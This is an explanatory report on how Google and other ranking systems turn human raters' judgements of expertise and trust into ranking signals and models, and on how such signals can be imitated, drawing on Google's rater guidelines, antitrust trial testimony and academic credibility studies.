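# Learned ranking of trust signals and their vulnerability to imitation

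## How search ranking works and what human raters judge

Search engines and recommender systems use ranking models, which score documents for a query or a user and sort them by score. For some questions, such as when to go to the emergency room or who may vote in an election, a good ranking puts trustworthy sources at the top. A model cannot measure trustworthiness directly, but engineers can train it to reward outward signs, such as an author's stated credentials, links from other sites, customer reviews or a professional style of writing. People who lack the expertise these signs suggest can often display them anyway.

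Google is an unusually well-documented case. It publishes the manual its human raters work from, and one of its executives has described the rating programme in court.

### From features to a score

A single query may match hundreds, thousands or even millions of pages, according to a new Google statement of principles quoted in *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026). That is too many to sort by hand, and before a program can compare the pages, engineers have to turn each one into numbers called features. Some features describe how well the page fits the query, such as the share of the query's words that appear in the title. Others describe the page alone, such as the number of other pages that link to it, and still others describe the whole site. Google designs its ranking systems to work mainly page by page, but they also use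 site-wide signals.

The simplest ranking model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Commercial systems usually replace this sum with decision trees or neural networks and use far more features. They still compute a number for each page from its features and put the page with the highest number first.

The weights come from training. Engineers collect labels, which are people's judgements of how good particular results are, and adjust the weights until the model's order agrees with the labels as far as possible. One common method works on pairs. If a labeller preferred page A to page B for some query, the pairwise logistic loss is

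L = ln(1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

where s(A) and s(B) are the model's scores for the two pages. The loss is close to zero when A is far ahead, 0.69 when the pages tie, and large when B is far ahead. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss, over a great many pairs.

In an invented example, a search engine ranks two pages for the query "how long does flu last". Page A, from a medical institute, matches the query's words only loosely but has many links from good sites. Page B, by an unknown author, repeats the query almost word for word but has few links. The engine scores each page from 0 to 1 on word match and on links, and initially gives word match a weight of 2 and links a weight of 0.5.

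| | Word match | Links | Score at the start | Score after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Page B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.90 | 1.74 |

At first, B's score is 0.3 higher than A's, and the loss is 0.85 because the labeller preferred A. A trails B by 0.3 on word match and leads by 0.6 on links. One training step (with a step size of 1) multiplies those two differences by 0.57, the probability the model currently gives to the wrong order, and adds the products to the weights. The weight on word match falls to 1.83 and the weight on links rises to 0.84. A second step takes them to 1.67 and 1.15. A now scores higher than B, and the loss has fallen to 0.60.

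The accuracy of each page's claims about influenza affected the calculation only through the label. The weight on links rose because links happened to distinguish the page the labeller liked from the one they did not.

### Trust signals, proxies and Goodhart's law

A link count in this role is a trust signal, an observable feature that people take as evidence that a source is trustworthy. Google uses the same example, saying that a page may be a trusted source on its topic if many quality pages link to it. *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), an overview for the public, explains that Google needs such clues because its systems often cannot tell from words or images alone whether something is exaggerated or incorrect, since search engines "do not understand content the way humans do".

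A trust signal is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Links are some evidence that people think well of a site when they link for their own reasons, but weaker evidence once site owners start buying links.

The labels are proxies too. A search company wants to know whether a page is accurate and serves the reader well, but the label is a score from a person who spent a few minutes on the page. It therefore matters who that person is and what they looked at.

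### Who the raters are

Google calls these people search quality raters. According to its November 2023 overview, there were about 16,000 of them: roughly 7,000 in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia-Pacific and 1,000 in Latin America. Together they speak more than 80 languages. Outside vendors employ them, and their number changes with the workload; an older Google blog post gave a figure of more than 10,000. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) still used the 2023 count in October 2026.

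Before they start, raters must study the manual and pass an exam on it. Pandu Nayak, then vice president of search at Google, said in court testimony in October 2023, quoted by Rijo, that raters have to "understand it, internalize it". The manual, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), is 182 pages long and dated 11 September 2025. It lists three things a rater needs to judge page quality well: experience of using the web as an ordinary user in the locale, a thorough knowledge of the guidelines, and practice. It does not list knowledge of the pages' subject matter. A rater who cannot understand a query may return the task and give "lack expertise" as the reason, and one of Google's examples is a query about patterns of cortisol secretion. Raters must also set aside their own opinions, religious beliefs and politics and apply the cultural standards of their locale.

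A Page Quality label on a medical article is therefore usually a layperson's judgment of whether the article shows signs of medical expertise. Google's manual largely explains how an outsider can find and weigh those signs.

Google uses human ratings in bulk to measure how well search is working and to give its systems examples of helpful and unhelpful results. No single rating changes a page's position in the results.

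### Rating the quality of a page

A Page Quality task consists of a web address and a grid for the rater's observations. The rater first works out the page's purpose, which may be to inform, sell, entertain or share a video. Google ranks no honest purpose above another, so an encyclopedia entry doesn't rate higher than a joke because of its purpose alone. If the page has a harmful purpose, deceives people about its purpose, could harm people or society, or is spam, the rater gives it the bottom score, Lowest, and can stop there.

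Raters look more closely at pages that pass this screening. They separate the main content, which directly helps the page achieve its purpose, from advertising and from supplementary content such as navigation links. Advertising alone does not count against a page. The main content plays a very large part in the rating, and raters judge it by the effort, originality, and talent or skill that went into it. On informational pages, they also consider accuracy. Google wants raters to spend a few minutes using the page, for example by reading the article, trying the calculator, or putting a product in the shopping cart to see whether the cart works.

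The rater also finds out who runs the site and who made the content, usually from the "about us" and "contact" pages, and then looks outside the site to learn what others think of it. Google requires this reputation research in every Page Quality task because content can look fine even when outside sources report fraud. The rater does an ordinary web search that excludes the site's own pages. For IBM, a rater might search for [ibm reviews -site:ibm.com]. Useful results include news articles, Wikipedia entries, awards, expert recommendations and ratings from independent organisations. Traffic statistics don't help because they don't show whether a site's reputation is good or bad.

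One of Google's worked examples is a shop that sells children's jungle gyms. Its own pages look normal, but reviews elsewhere describe customers who paid and received nothing, and a news article reports financial fraud, so every page on the site deserves the Lowest rating.

Reputation has to fit the topic, since a site can be a good source of funny videos and a bad source of financial advice. For individual authors in a professional field, degrees, peer validation, expert co-authors and citations count as evidence of reputation. The process is partly circular, because Google recommends that raters do their research on Google, where the existing ranking affects what they find.

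The rater then draws the findings together under four headings, which Google abbreviates as E-E-A-T:

- Experience is first-hand or life experience of the topic. A product review by someone who has used the product has it.
- Expertise is the necessary knowledge or skill. Google contrasts rewiring advice from a skilled electrician with advice from a lover of antique houses who knows nothing about wiring.
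- Authoritativeness is standing as a go-to source. For passport renewal, only the official government page has it in full.
- Trust is the extent to which the page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable.

Trust is the most important part of E-E-A-T, and experience, expertise and authoritativeness matter because they support it. An untrustworthy page has low E-E-A-T even if its author is an expert. Google gives the example of a highly skilled scammer whom other people regard as the authority on running scams.

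Raters score page quality on a sliding scale of Lowest, Low, Medium, High and Highest, with a half-step between each adjacent pair. Medium covers pages with nothing wrong but nothing special, and pages that mix clear strengths with a mild weakness. Weaknesses count more than strengths. A page can earn High for its main content, reputation or E-E-A-T alone, but a single Low attribute is enough for Low. Raters must give Low to a page that lacks the E-E-A-T its purpose requires, even if its reputation is good.

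In one of Google's examples, an article on how long the flu lasts gets a Low rating because there is no evidence that its author has medical expertise. In another, a reference page on seasonal flu gets Highest because it belongs to a medical site with a reputation as one of the best. Neither explanation mentions any specific statement about influenza. Raters do judge content in other cases. A poorly written article on curing stomach flu gets Lowest partly because its advice departs from standard medical guidance. But when a layperson cannot easily find an error, the rating depends on evidence about the source.

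### The stricter standard for health, money and civic topics

Raters hold the influenza pages to a high standard because of their subject. Google uses the term "Your Money or Your Life", or YMYL, for topics that could significantly affect people's health, safety or financial security, or the welfare of society. The 2025 guidelines include government, civics and elections by name. For doubtful cases, Google suggests that raters ask whether a careful person would seek out experts or highly trusted sources to prevent harm, or whether most people would be content to ask a friend. Evacuation routes for a tsunami are clearly YMYL, a weather forecast may be, and a list of music award winners is not.

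Raters apply the most scrutiny to pages on clear YMYL ("Your Money or Your Life") topics. They judge accuracy by whether the content agrees with well-established expert consensus, and they judge a site's reputation by its standing among experts in the field, treating recommendations from professional societies as strong evidence. They give highly inexpert pages the Lowest rating.

Pages based on personal experience can still have high E-E-A-T. A forum where patients describe how they are coping with liver cancer treatment may qualify if the content is safe and consistent with expert consensus, but a comparison of treatment options and life expectancies should come from experts. The same distinction applies to money and politics. Anyone may make a funny video about the misery of filling in tax forms, but instructions for filling them in require expertise.

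### Rating how well a result meets the need

Unlike Page Quality, the Needs Met rating depends on the query. It measures how useful a result is to the person who typed the query. The rater uses the language and location given in the task to work out what that person probably wanted, then picks a point on a separate five-point scale, which Google described in its 2023 overview. Fully Meets is reserved for the one specific result that a query clearly seeks. Highly Meets is for very helpful results and Moderately Meets is for helpful ones. Slightly Meets is for less helpful results, or helpful results for an unlikely reading of the query. Fails to Meet is for results that would satisfy almost nobody, such as a page on the Turkish city of Batman for a user in California who searched for "batman".

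A page can rate very differently on the two scales. Google gives the example of an encyclopedia article on cash machines, which is very helpful to someone who wants their history but fails to meet the needs of a person in Livingston, Wyoming, who typed "atm near me". Trust also affects the Needs Met rating, since raters have to consider whether a result is accurate and trustworthy when the query seeks information. But raters consider most of the evidence about expertise under Page Quality.

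### What raters distrust, and where their evidence comes from

Raters have most reason to doubt what site owners and authors write about themselves. Google tells them to treat "about us" pages and author profiles sceptically, as a starting point, and to believe reputable independent sources where these disagree with a site's account of itself. Raters should give a Low rating for overstated claims of expertise and a Lowest rating for deceptive ones, including invented author profiles.

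Raters should also be wary of other things that look like evidence. Anyone can write a customer review, including the shop's owner or someone the owner has hired, so raters should read many reviews and give more weight to what they describe than to the stars. A manufacturer's praise for its own product carries little weight, as does a review by an influencer the manufacturer pays. Official-looking logos prove nothing by themselves. In one example, a shoe shop displays the badge of the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that rates businesses, but has no apparent connection to it. Harmful pages can imitate the look of a scientific paper or an encyclopedia entry, and raters should check pages on real government and university sites too.

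Google lists three sources of evidence for E-E-A-T: what creators say about themselves, what is visible on the page, and what others say about them. When considering imitation, the first two can be grouped together, because both are on the page or site, where the owner controls nearly everything. The third is elsewhere, and the rater has to find it.

| On the page or site | Elsewhere |
|---|---|
| "About us" text, author profiles, stated credentials | Independent biographies, verifiable credentials, employment history |
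| Effort, originality and skill visible in the main content | Other pages that show whether the content is a copy |
| Factual statements | Expert consensus against which to check them |
| Reviews and comments that the site displays | Reviews on independent sites |
| Contact details, returns policy, logos | News reports of awards or fraud, recommendations by professional societies |

Owners do not fully control all the evidence on their pages. Strangers write the comments under a video, although the page's owner can usually delete them. Some on-page evidence is also hard to fake, such as Google's example of a video of a hairdresser at work, which shows the skill directly. Sometimes a site's own text undermines its claims. One parenting blog in the guidelines promises reliable information for families on its articles, but its terms of use describe the articles as a proof of concept for AI enthusiasts,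 partly machine-written and not for the general public.

Google asks raters to research doubtful claims only as far as the time for the task allows.

Google expects outside sources to mention large sites and well-known authors. For small sites, it treats a lack of mentions as a sign of neither high nor low quality, because many local businesses and community groups rely on word of mouth. A page on such a site can still be rated High or even Highest, but the rater must pay extra attention to the other considerations, especially on YMYL topics. This is fair to honest newcomers, and penalizing obscurity would entrench sites that are already famous. But where outside evidence is missing, the rating relies more on the left-hand column, which the page's owner writes.

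A medical page on dry socket, a complication of tooth extraction, gets the Lowest rating because it names no author, owner or contact. The site's owner can fix this in an afternoon by adding those details, whether or not they are true.

### How the guidelines became public and changed

Google at first kept the manual confidential. Copies leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012, according to Rijo, and in 2013 Google released a 43-page abridgement of the manual, which then ran to 161 pages. It published the full document on 19 November 2015. Google had added E-A-T, with a single E for expertise, to the manual in 2013 or 2014 (accounts differ). In July 2018 it rewrote the manual and built much of the language on quality around E-A-T.

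Google usually revises the guidelines in response to problems. It added examples of hoaxes and misleading pages in 2017, and in 2020 it explained when a dictionary result is useful, because raters had found that hard to judge. The July 2022 edition narrowed YMYL to topics where inaccuracy could cause significant harm (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th*, 2022). In December 2022 Google (2022) added the second E, for experience, to credit content by people who have used a product or visited a place. The November 2023 edition simplified the Needs Met definitions and expanded the advice on forums, but Google (2023) did not consider these changes a major shift.

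The January 2025 edition was a larger step, growing from 170 to 181 pages. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025) attributes the growth mainly to its coverage of spam. Rijo notes that the edition also gave raters their first definition of generative AI and let them rate machine-made content Lowest if it adds little value. The September 2025 edition revised the YMYL definitions and added examples for AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google shows with search results. Google described it as a minor update, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*. Rijo still treated it as the current edition on 2 October 2026, and Google appears not to have released a successor by late November.

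Site owners can thus read what raters look for. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* reports that Google's help page for publishers now lists the four attributes that raters check in main content (effort, originality, talent or skill, and accuracy). But John Mueller of Google warned in May 2026 that the rater guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking", in a post that Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) quotes.

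## How rater scores enter Google's ranking models

Google says little publicly about what happens to a rating after a rater submits it. The best evidence comes from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case in which the US government and a group of states accused Google in 2020 of illegally shutting rivals out of the search market. Part of the dispute was over why Google's results were better than its rivals', and in particular how much Google gained from having more users and therefore more clicks to learn from, so Judge Amit Mehta had to hear how the ranking works.

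Nayak, who led Google's search quality team, testified on 18 October 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023) records his answers to Google's lawyer, and its *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) for that afternoon records the government's cross-examination. Mehta ruled against Google in 2024 and then had to choose remedies. In early 2025, Nayak and another Google engineer, HJ Kim, explained the ranking system to James Allan, Google's expert witness, on separate calls that Google's lawyers joined. Notes of the calls later became exhibits: the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) and *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025).

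The notes are summaries with many redactions. Google was fighting proposals to make it share data with competitors, and both engineers stressed how easily a competitor could copy its work. They had a motive to make the signals sound simple to reproduce, but no obvious reason to invent a role for raters.

### The information satisfaction score

According to Nayak, a good result is relevant to the query and, whenever possible, comes from a reliable source. Raters score a sample of queries and their results by the published guidelines. Google combines the scores for each query, then combines them across the sample to get the information satisfaction (IS) score, a number from 0 to 100 that is its top-level measure of search quality.

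One point is a large difference on this scale. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that removing all of Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point. He said Google led Bing by three to four points.

Nayak did not give the formula, but part of it came out through the expert witnesses. They worked with a version named IS4@5, which covers the top five positions on the results page. Oard (2023), in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard*, appeared for the government and showed the weight of each position: 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2, or one divided by the rank. If the score for a query is a weighted average, it has the form

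IS = (r₁ + r₂/2 + r₃/3 + r₄/4 + r₅/5) / 2.28

where r₁ is the raters' score for the top result, r₂ the score for the next one, and so on. The top result then accounts for 44% of the total and the fifth for 9%.

Suppose the five results for a query have scores of 40, 60, 90, 50 and 50, and the query's IS score is 54. An engineer changes the ranking to move the third result to the top and keeps the others in order. The IS score rises to 67 without any new ratings.

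Google also tracks a separate page quality metric, which Nayak described as a measure of how reliable the results are, and it sets yearly targets for both. He said Google pays for ratings, even though counting clicks would cost nothing extra, because people click on sensational headlines and an engine that followed clicks would promote clickbait. Across many experiments, Google has noticed that page quality is "a little anticorrelated with clicks". When engineers make results slightly more reliable, the live experiments tend to come out slightly worse. Nayak thinks such changes are good for users in the long run, and he relies on the raters' judgement as evidence.

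### How ratings decide which changes Google launches

Google's engineers test ranking changes against stored ratings. Nayak described a typical set of 15,000 queries whose results raters have already scored. An engineer runs these queries through the altered system. Most of the results are the same as before, perhaps in a different order, so their old scores still apply. Raters score only the new results, and the engineer then compares the experiment's IS score with the current system's.

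This makes experiments easy to run. They need little or no approval, and one bar on a chart shown at the trial represented 616,386 experiments. Side-by-side tests, in which a rater compares results from the existing and altered systems and picks the better set, are slower and rarer. Google also runs live experiments, in which it mixes results from both systems into a single list and uses people's clicks to work out which system did better.

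Google used all three kinds of test in a 2017 decision about Navboost, a system that records which results people clicked for which queries. Engineers wanted to cut its data from 18 months of clicks to 13 to process it faster. Search quality did not change meaningfully, and Google made the change. Nayak said launch decisions generally draw on human evaluation, live traffic and practical matters such as computing capacity, speed and complexity.

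Ratings can shape the ranking through these decisions even where no model trains on the ratings. If engineers try many changes and tend to keep the ones that raise the IS score, the system moves towards whatever raters reward, and away from anything they overlook that conflicts with a higher score.

Google has tested whether a higher IS score benefits users by changing the quality of its results and measuring whether people searched more or less. Usage changed linearly with the score over the range Google tested, rising when the score rose and falling when it fell, though the size of the effect remains confidential. This is evidence that raters and users broadly want the same things. But usage, like the IS score, is only a proxy for benefit, because a person who believes a false answer about a medicine has no reason to search less.

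In internal documents quoted by Oard, Google staff warned that raters may not understand technical queries, cannot accurately judge popularity, and sometimes undervalue fresh results. In one document, staff were told to treat the score as "an approximation of user utility". The government's lawyer read out a 2019 slide contrasting users, who may have years of experience with a topic, with raters, who have a few minutes to grasp it. Nayak agreed that the two groups judge with different background knowledge. He said a change that improves IS may dissatisfy specific users, but that in aggregate the score correlates with helpfulness.

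### Signals that engineers build by hand

Ratings also help set the numbers in Google's ranking formula. Google calls the formula's inputs signals, and Nayak said in 2025 that there were more than 100 raw signals. In the U.S. Department of Justice exhibit, Kim said that engineers build almost all signals by hand, apart from RankBrain and DeepRank, which are neural networks. Building signals by hand lets engineers know what to fix when something breaks.

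The work consists largely of fitting curves. An engineer takes something measurable about a page and passes it through a function, often a sigmoid:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − t)))

Here x is the measurement, t is a threshold and k sets how steep the curve is. The output is close to 0 for pages far below the threshold, 0.5 for pages on it and close to 1 for pages far above it. In the extreme case, an engineer looks at the data and picks the threshold by eye. For most signals, Google runs a regression, which finds the curve that best fits the data. Kim's examples of this data were page content and structure, users' clicks, and labels from human raters.

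In an invented example, a signal measures how original a page's text is, from 0 to 10. A regression on raters' labels sets the threshold at 6, and k is 1, so a page that measures 5 gets a value of 0.27. A year later, Google repeats the regression with new labels from more lenient raters, and the threshold falls to 5. Every page that measures 5 now gets 0.5, including the many that no rater has seen.

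Google also uses rater scores to decide how much weight to give clicks. According to a list of ranking components and their data that Oard reproduced, engineers wrote functions for Navboost, which consists of click records, and then set their parameters to maximise the IS ratings of the resulting rankings. Nayak explained, in the U.S. Department of Justice notes of his call, that Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for a better experience. An early click signal also favoured whichever result was already at the top, since people click there more, and an engineer had to correct for position.

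Nayak also described how the pieces add up. Google combines raw signals into top-level ones by adding their logarithms, each with its own weight:

S = w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + … + wₙ log xₙ

With logarithms, doubling a raw signal always adds the same amount to S. If one signal were a count of links, going from 10 links to 20 would help a page as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

Kim divided the final score into a few broad parts, including topicality, Navboost and quality. Topicality measures how well a page matches the query, based on the page's words, the links that point to it and the clicks it has received. Google calls its quality score Q*, pronounced "Q star", and Kim equated it with trustworthiness. He called it incredibly important and said that page quality is what people complain about most.

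Q* depends largely on the site and mostly stays the same from one query to the next, so Google has usually settled how far to trust a source before anyone types a query. This matches the way raters work, since a Page Quality task has no query and much of the reputation research is about the site. For a narrow technical question, though, Google may favour a reputable site that is more technical over a reputable general one.

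One of the inputs to Q* is PageRank, Google's original link measure. Kim described it as a signal of distance from a known good source. On this description, a page one or two links away from a trusted site does better than a page many links away, and a thousand links from unknown sites may do little for a page. The notes do not record Kim saying who picks the good sources. The public copy has a gap where he began to explain what Q* is about, so readers cannot tell from it whether Q* uses raters' labels.

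### Models that Google fine-tunes on ratings

Nayak testified that from 2004 to 2014, his first decade at Google Search, the company used little machine learning in ranking because engineers wanted to understand their system in detail. That changed in 2015 with RankBrain, a neural network that scores how relevant a page is to a query. DeepRank, which followed, uses BERT, a language model that Google's researchers published in 2018, to take account of word order and context. RankEmbed turns queries and pages into points in a space of many dimensions and treats a page as relevant if its point is near the query's. RankEmbedBERT is a later version that adds BERT.

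Google trains all three models in two stages. They first learn from search logs, the records of what people typed and clicked. Google then fine-tunes them, which means it continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, in this case results that raters have scored. When the government's lawyer suggested to Nayak that Google fine-tunes RankBrain on IS data, he answered, "That is correct." He also confirmed this for RankEmbedBERT. The explicit statement that Google fine-tunes DeepRank comes from Oard's list, and it agrees with Nayak's testimony that morning that all three models use both search logs and rater scores.

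| Component | What it does | Data from users | Use of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navboost | Records clicks for each query | 13 months of clicks | Engineers set its parameters to maximise IS |
| RankBrain | Rescores the top 20 or 30 results | Queries and clicks | Fine-tuning |
| DeepRank | Ranks with a fuller grasp of language | Queries and clicks | Fine-tuning |
| RankEmbedBERT | Finds extra pages and helps rank them | A small sample of search logs | Fine-tuning |

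Oard's list also includes QBST and Term Weighting. For these two, Google used ratings to train the step that blends their output into the ranking.

Nayak agreed that Google could not train RankBrain on rater data alone. The logs contain far more examples, including rare queries and recent events that a sample of rated results would miss. Google then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller number of human ratings to correct what it learned from clicks.

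According to an issue of Google's internal ranking newsletter, DeepRank could learn from rater scores the "common-sense that raters rely on to guesstimate relevance", but it lacked the capacity for the vast knowledge of the world needed to capture what users prefer. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that this limit reflected the cost of training, and that models can acquire such knowledge, since newer language models do so from the web. Even so, a model trained to guess as raters do learns from people who were often outsiders to the subject.

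Google uses the outputs of these networks as additional signals, which it weighs against each other and against older ones such as page quality. Nayak said there was "no sense in which we have turned over our ranking" to the networks. The reason, according to a 2019 presentation, was that deep learning was still a black box, and Google had put protections in place to limit it.

Oard objected that training on the same kind of score that measures success is "teaching to the test". Google fine-tunes its models on IS ratings and Bing does not, so Google's results may score well on IS partly because its models have learned what raters like. If so, the 3.9-point gap that Google's expert measured between the two engines overstates the real difference in quality. The objection is sound in principle and an instance of Goodhart's law, but Oard's public slides contain no estimate of how much of the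 gap it explains. Google found that people search more when IS rises, which suggests that the score still reflects quality at least in part.

### How much data RankEmbed needed

Accounts of RankEmbed's training data differ. In 2023 Nayak testified that Google trained RankEmbedBERT on clicks and queries and fine-tuned it on raters' scores. According to the notes of January 2025, he said that Google trained RankEmbed on a sample from a single month of search data. The notes do not mention raters. In *United States v. Google LLC*, his opinion of 2 September, Mehta (2025) wrote that both models rely on scores from human raters and a percentage of 70 days of search logs. The public version of the opinion omits the percentage.

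Mehta, who had heard evidence from both sides, named raters' scores as one of the model's two main sources. Nayak's account in the 2025 call does not contradict this, because he was explaining how little search data a competitor would need to build a similar model and had no reason to list the other inputs.

The figures of a month and 70 days are harder to reconcile. Google launched RankEmbed first and added BERT later, and it retrains its models on fresh data, so the two figures may refer to different versions. Neither source gives the dates that would confirm this. The figures also don't show which sample was larger, since a tenth of 70 days' logs is only a week's worth of data. In both accounts, though, the model needed a small fraction of Google's traffic.

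Mehta ordered Google to share the click and query data behind RankEmbed with qualified competitors. The government had conceded that Google could keep the raters' scores private, so the order won't let outsiders see them.

### Content farms and the Panda update

Google's work on page quality began with an imitation problem. Kim started the page quality team around 2008 (about 17 years before his 2025 call), when content farms appeared. He said these companies paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. Nayak described the same problem in Google's rankings. One of Google's signals judged a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it. Advertisers built large websites of useless text only to appear in search results and show advertisements, and engineers had to develop new signals to promote better material.

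The best-known response came in February 2011, when Google launched a change that noticeably affected about 12% of its US queries. It became known as Panda, after an engineer who had worked on it. Amit Singhal, then head of ranking, and Matt Cutts, head of the web spam team, explained it to Wired the following month. Google had shown websites to outside testers and asked everyday questions about trust, such as whether they would be comfortable giving a site their credit card number or giving their children medicine it prescribed. It also asked whether a site was authoritative and whether it had too many advertisements.

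Google then built a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups. Singhal compared the task to placing red and green points in a space and finding a plane with most of the red ones on one side. Each site is a point whose position depends on its measurable features. With a plane as the boundary, a site passes only if the weighted sum of its features, the same kind of sum used in the simplest ranking model, is above a cut-off. Training sets the weights and the cut-off so that as many sites as possible fall on the side where the testers put them. Google can then apply the rule to sites that no tester has visited.

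Google checked the classifier against data it had not used to build it. Users of its Chrome browser could install an extension that blocked sites they disliked, and the Panda update caught 84% of the few dozen sites they blocked most. The classifier had evidently picked up something that people outside the test also cared about. But the testers had reported whether they would trust a site with their children's health, and most could not have known whether its medical advice was right. Panda is the clearest public case of Google turning laypeople's impressions of trustworthiness into a ranking rule.

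Content farms did not end there. Kim remarked in 2025 that people still complain about quality and that AI makes the problem worse.

### Do ratings affect ranking?

Google says publicly that ratings do not directly affect ranking, and in a narrow sense the court record supports this. Neither engineer described a system that moves a page up or down based on the score a rater gave it. With about 16,000 raters, such a system could reach very few of the billions of pages in the index.

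Ratings affect ranking through settings that apply to all pages. Google uses them to help set the thresholds of hand-built signals, to adjust the weights in neural networks, and to help decide whether to launch a change. The site owner in the invented example gained when the threshold moved from 6 to 5, whether or not a rater had visited the site. Google's fuller explanation, that ratings give its systems examples of helpful and unhelpful results, is consistent with this. The short version is misleading if readers take it to mean that raters have no influence on which results come first.

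Pages in the training data may be an exception. Models often fit their training examples better than new ones, so a rating could have a slightly stronger effect on the page that received it. Neither the testimony nor the notes indicate whether this happens at Google.

It is less clear which ratings the models learn from, because "IS data" could cover Needs Met ratings, Page Quality ratings or both. Nayak called relevance and reliability the two major pieces of IS, so Google's fine-tuning data may well include some judgement of reliability. But he also spoke of page quality as a metric separate from IS.

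Most of the other evidence points to Needs Met. Nayak said that raters judge how well results match queries, and he called RankBrain's output a relevance score. The newsletter on DeepRank was also about guessing relevance. Nayak said that Google balances the networks' outputs against page quality signals, among other things, which would make little sense if the networks were already supposed to measure quality.

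Most likely, the neural networks learned mainly what raters find relevant, and Google handles trust mainly through Q* and similar signals. Page Quality ratings may have helped calibrate those signals, since Kim mentioned raters' labels in connection with most hand-built signals, but he did not say which labels he meant. Google has trained a classifier on human judgements of trust at least once, for Panda.

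Google may also have changed how its ranking models use rater scores. Nayak said in January 2025 that Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with large language models in a more prominent role.

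## Can a model learn expertise and trust from rated pages?

Because Google's ratings are private, outsiders cannot check how well its ranking models reproduce them. Researchers elsewhere have gathered their own ratings of websites and tested whether models can predict them. People who cite this work often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- A model can predict the score a rater would give. To test this, researchers compare its scores with ratings they kept out of its training.
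- A model can recognise expertise. Here they need evidence that does not come from a layperson's impression of the page, such as a specialist's check of what it says.
- A model can still recognise expertise after authors have adapted to it. For this, they have to give authors a reason to change their pages and then measure again.

Nearly all the experiments so far test only the prediction of ratings.

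### Early collections of rated pages

For *Augmenting Web Pages and Search Results to Support Credibility Assessment* (2011), Julia Schwarz and Meredith Ringel Morris of Microsoft compiled 1,000 pages from search results on topics such as health, politics and finance. Each page has one credibility score from 1 to 5. They wanted to help readers rather than train a model. They found that people judged credibility more accurately when search results also showed facts that are hard to see on a page, such as its popularity among specialists.

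Alexandra Olteanu and colleagues, in *Web Credibility* (2013), used the Microsoft scores to train a classifier. Their features covered each page's text, design and links, and its popularity on sites such as Facebook and Twitter. The classifier separated credible from non-credible pages with 75% accuracy. When they predicted the score instead, the average error was 53% smaller than with random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since giving every page a middling score would also beat it. Because each page has only one score, the collection cannot show how often a second rater would have disagreed.

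The Content Credibility Corpus (Kąkol, Nielek and Wierzbicki, 2017) contains over 15,000 evaluations of more than 5,000 pages by more than 2,000 people, who also explained their scores. Many of the pages have several raters. The researchers sorted the explanations into factors and built a model that predicts the scores from those factors. The model describes what leads ordinary web users to believe a page, whether or not they are right to. Ratings by specialists would be better evidence of expertise, but Lewandowski noted in *Credibility in Web Search Engines* (2012) that such studies are rare because expert jurors are expensive and checking credibility takes a long time.

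The Health On the Net Foundation in Switzerland certified health websites that followed its code of conduct, the HONcode. Its experts checked each applicant against eight principles. Boyer and Dolamic (2015), in *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection*, tested a text classifier against those experts on 27 sites. One principle, authority, requires a site to state its authors' qualifications. When the classifier reported that a site met this principle, the experts agreed 85% of the time, but it found only 52% of the sites that the experts judged to meet it.

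Even a perfect classifier of this kind would detect only a statement of qualifications, not the qualifications themselves. Such a statement still has some value as evidence. *Thoracic Surgery Information on the Internet* reports earlier research finding that HONcode certification significantly predicted the scientific quality of a site's information, though many good sites lacked the seal because they had to apply for it. But a site needed no expertise to display the seal. In a letter printed in Nater, Boyer and Eysenbach (2000), *Debate about evaluation and monitoring of sites carrying the HON-Logo*, the HON Foundation acknowledged that one site had used it fraudulently until the foundation objected.

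These experiments assessed pages one at a time, but a search engine has to rank them. Lioma, Simonsen and Larsen (2017) knew of no measure that scored a ranking on both relevance and credibility, so they proposed several in *Evaluation Measures for Relevance and Credibility in Ranked Lists*. Some of these count an error wherever a result is directly above one that should outrank it on relevance or credibility, and they give more weight to errors near the top. The evaluator chooses how heavily to penalise low credibility compared with low relevance. A ranking can therefore score lower for putting a relevant but unreliable page first, but only if sound credibility scores are available.

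### Language models that rate news sites

Researchers can now ask a language model how credible a site is, without choosing features or training a classifier. Most have tested this on news outlets, because NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) employ people to rate thousands of them by published criteria.

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023, updated 2025), Yang and Menczer gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta only the addresses of 7,523 news sites. Each model had to rate each site from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if it knew nothing about it. They compared the answers with a list that combines six sets of expert ratings, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The models' correlation with the experts averaged 0.50 and ranged from 0.45 to 0.55. Their correlation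 with each other averaged 0.79.

That much agreement among models from three companies is only weak evidence that they are right, because the models probably learned from much the same web text and could easily share the same mistakes. The experts' ratings suggest that they do.

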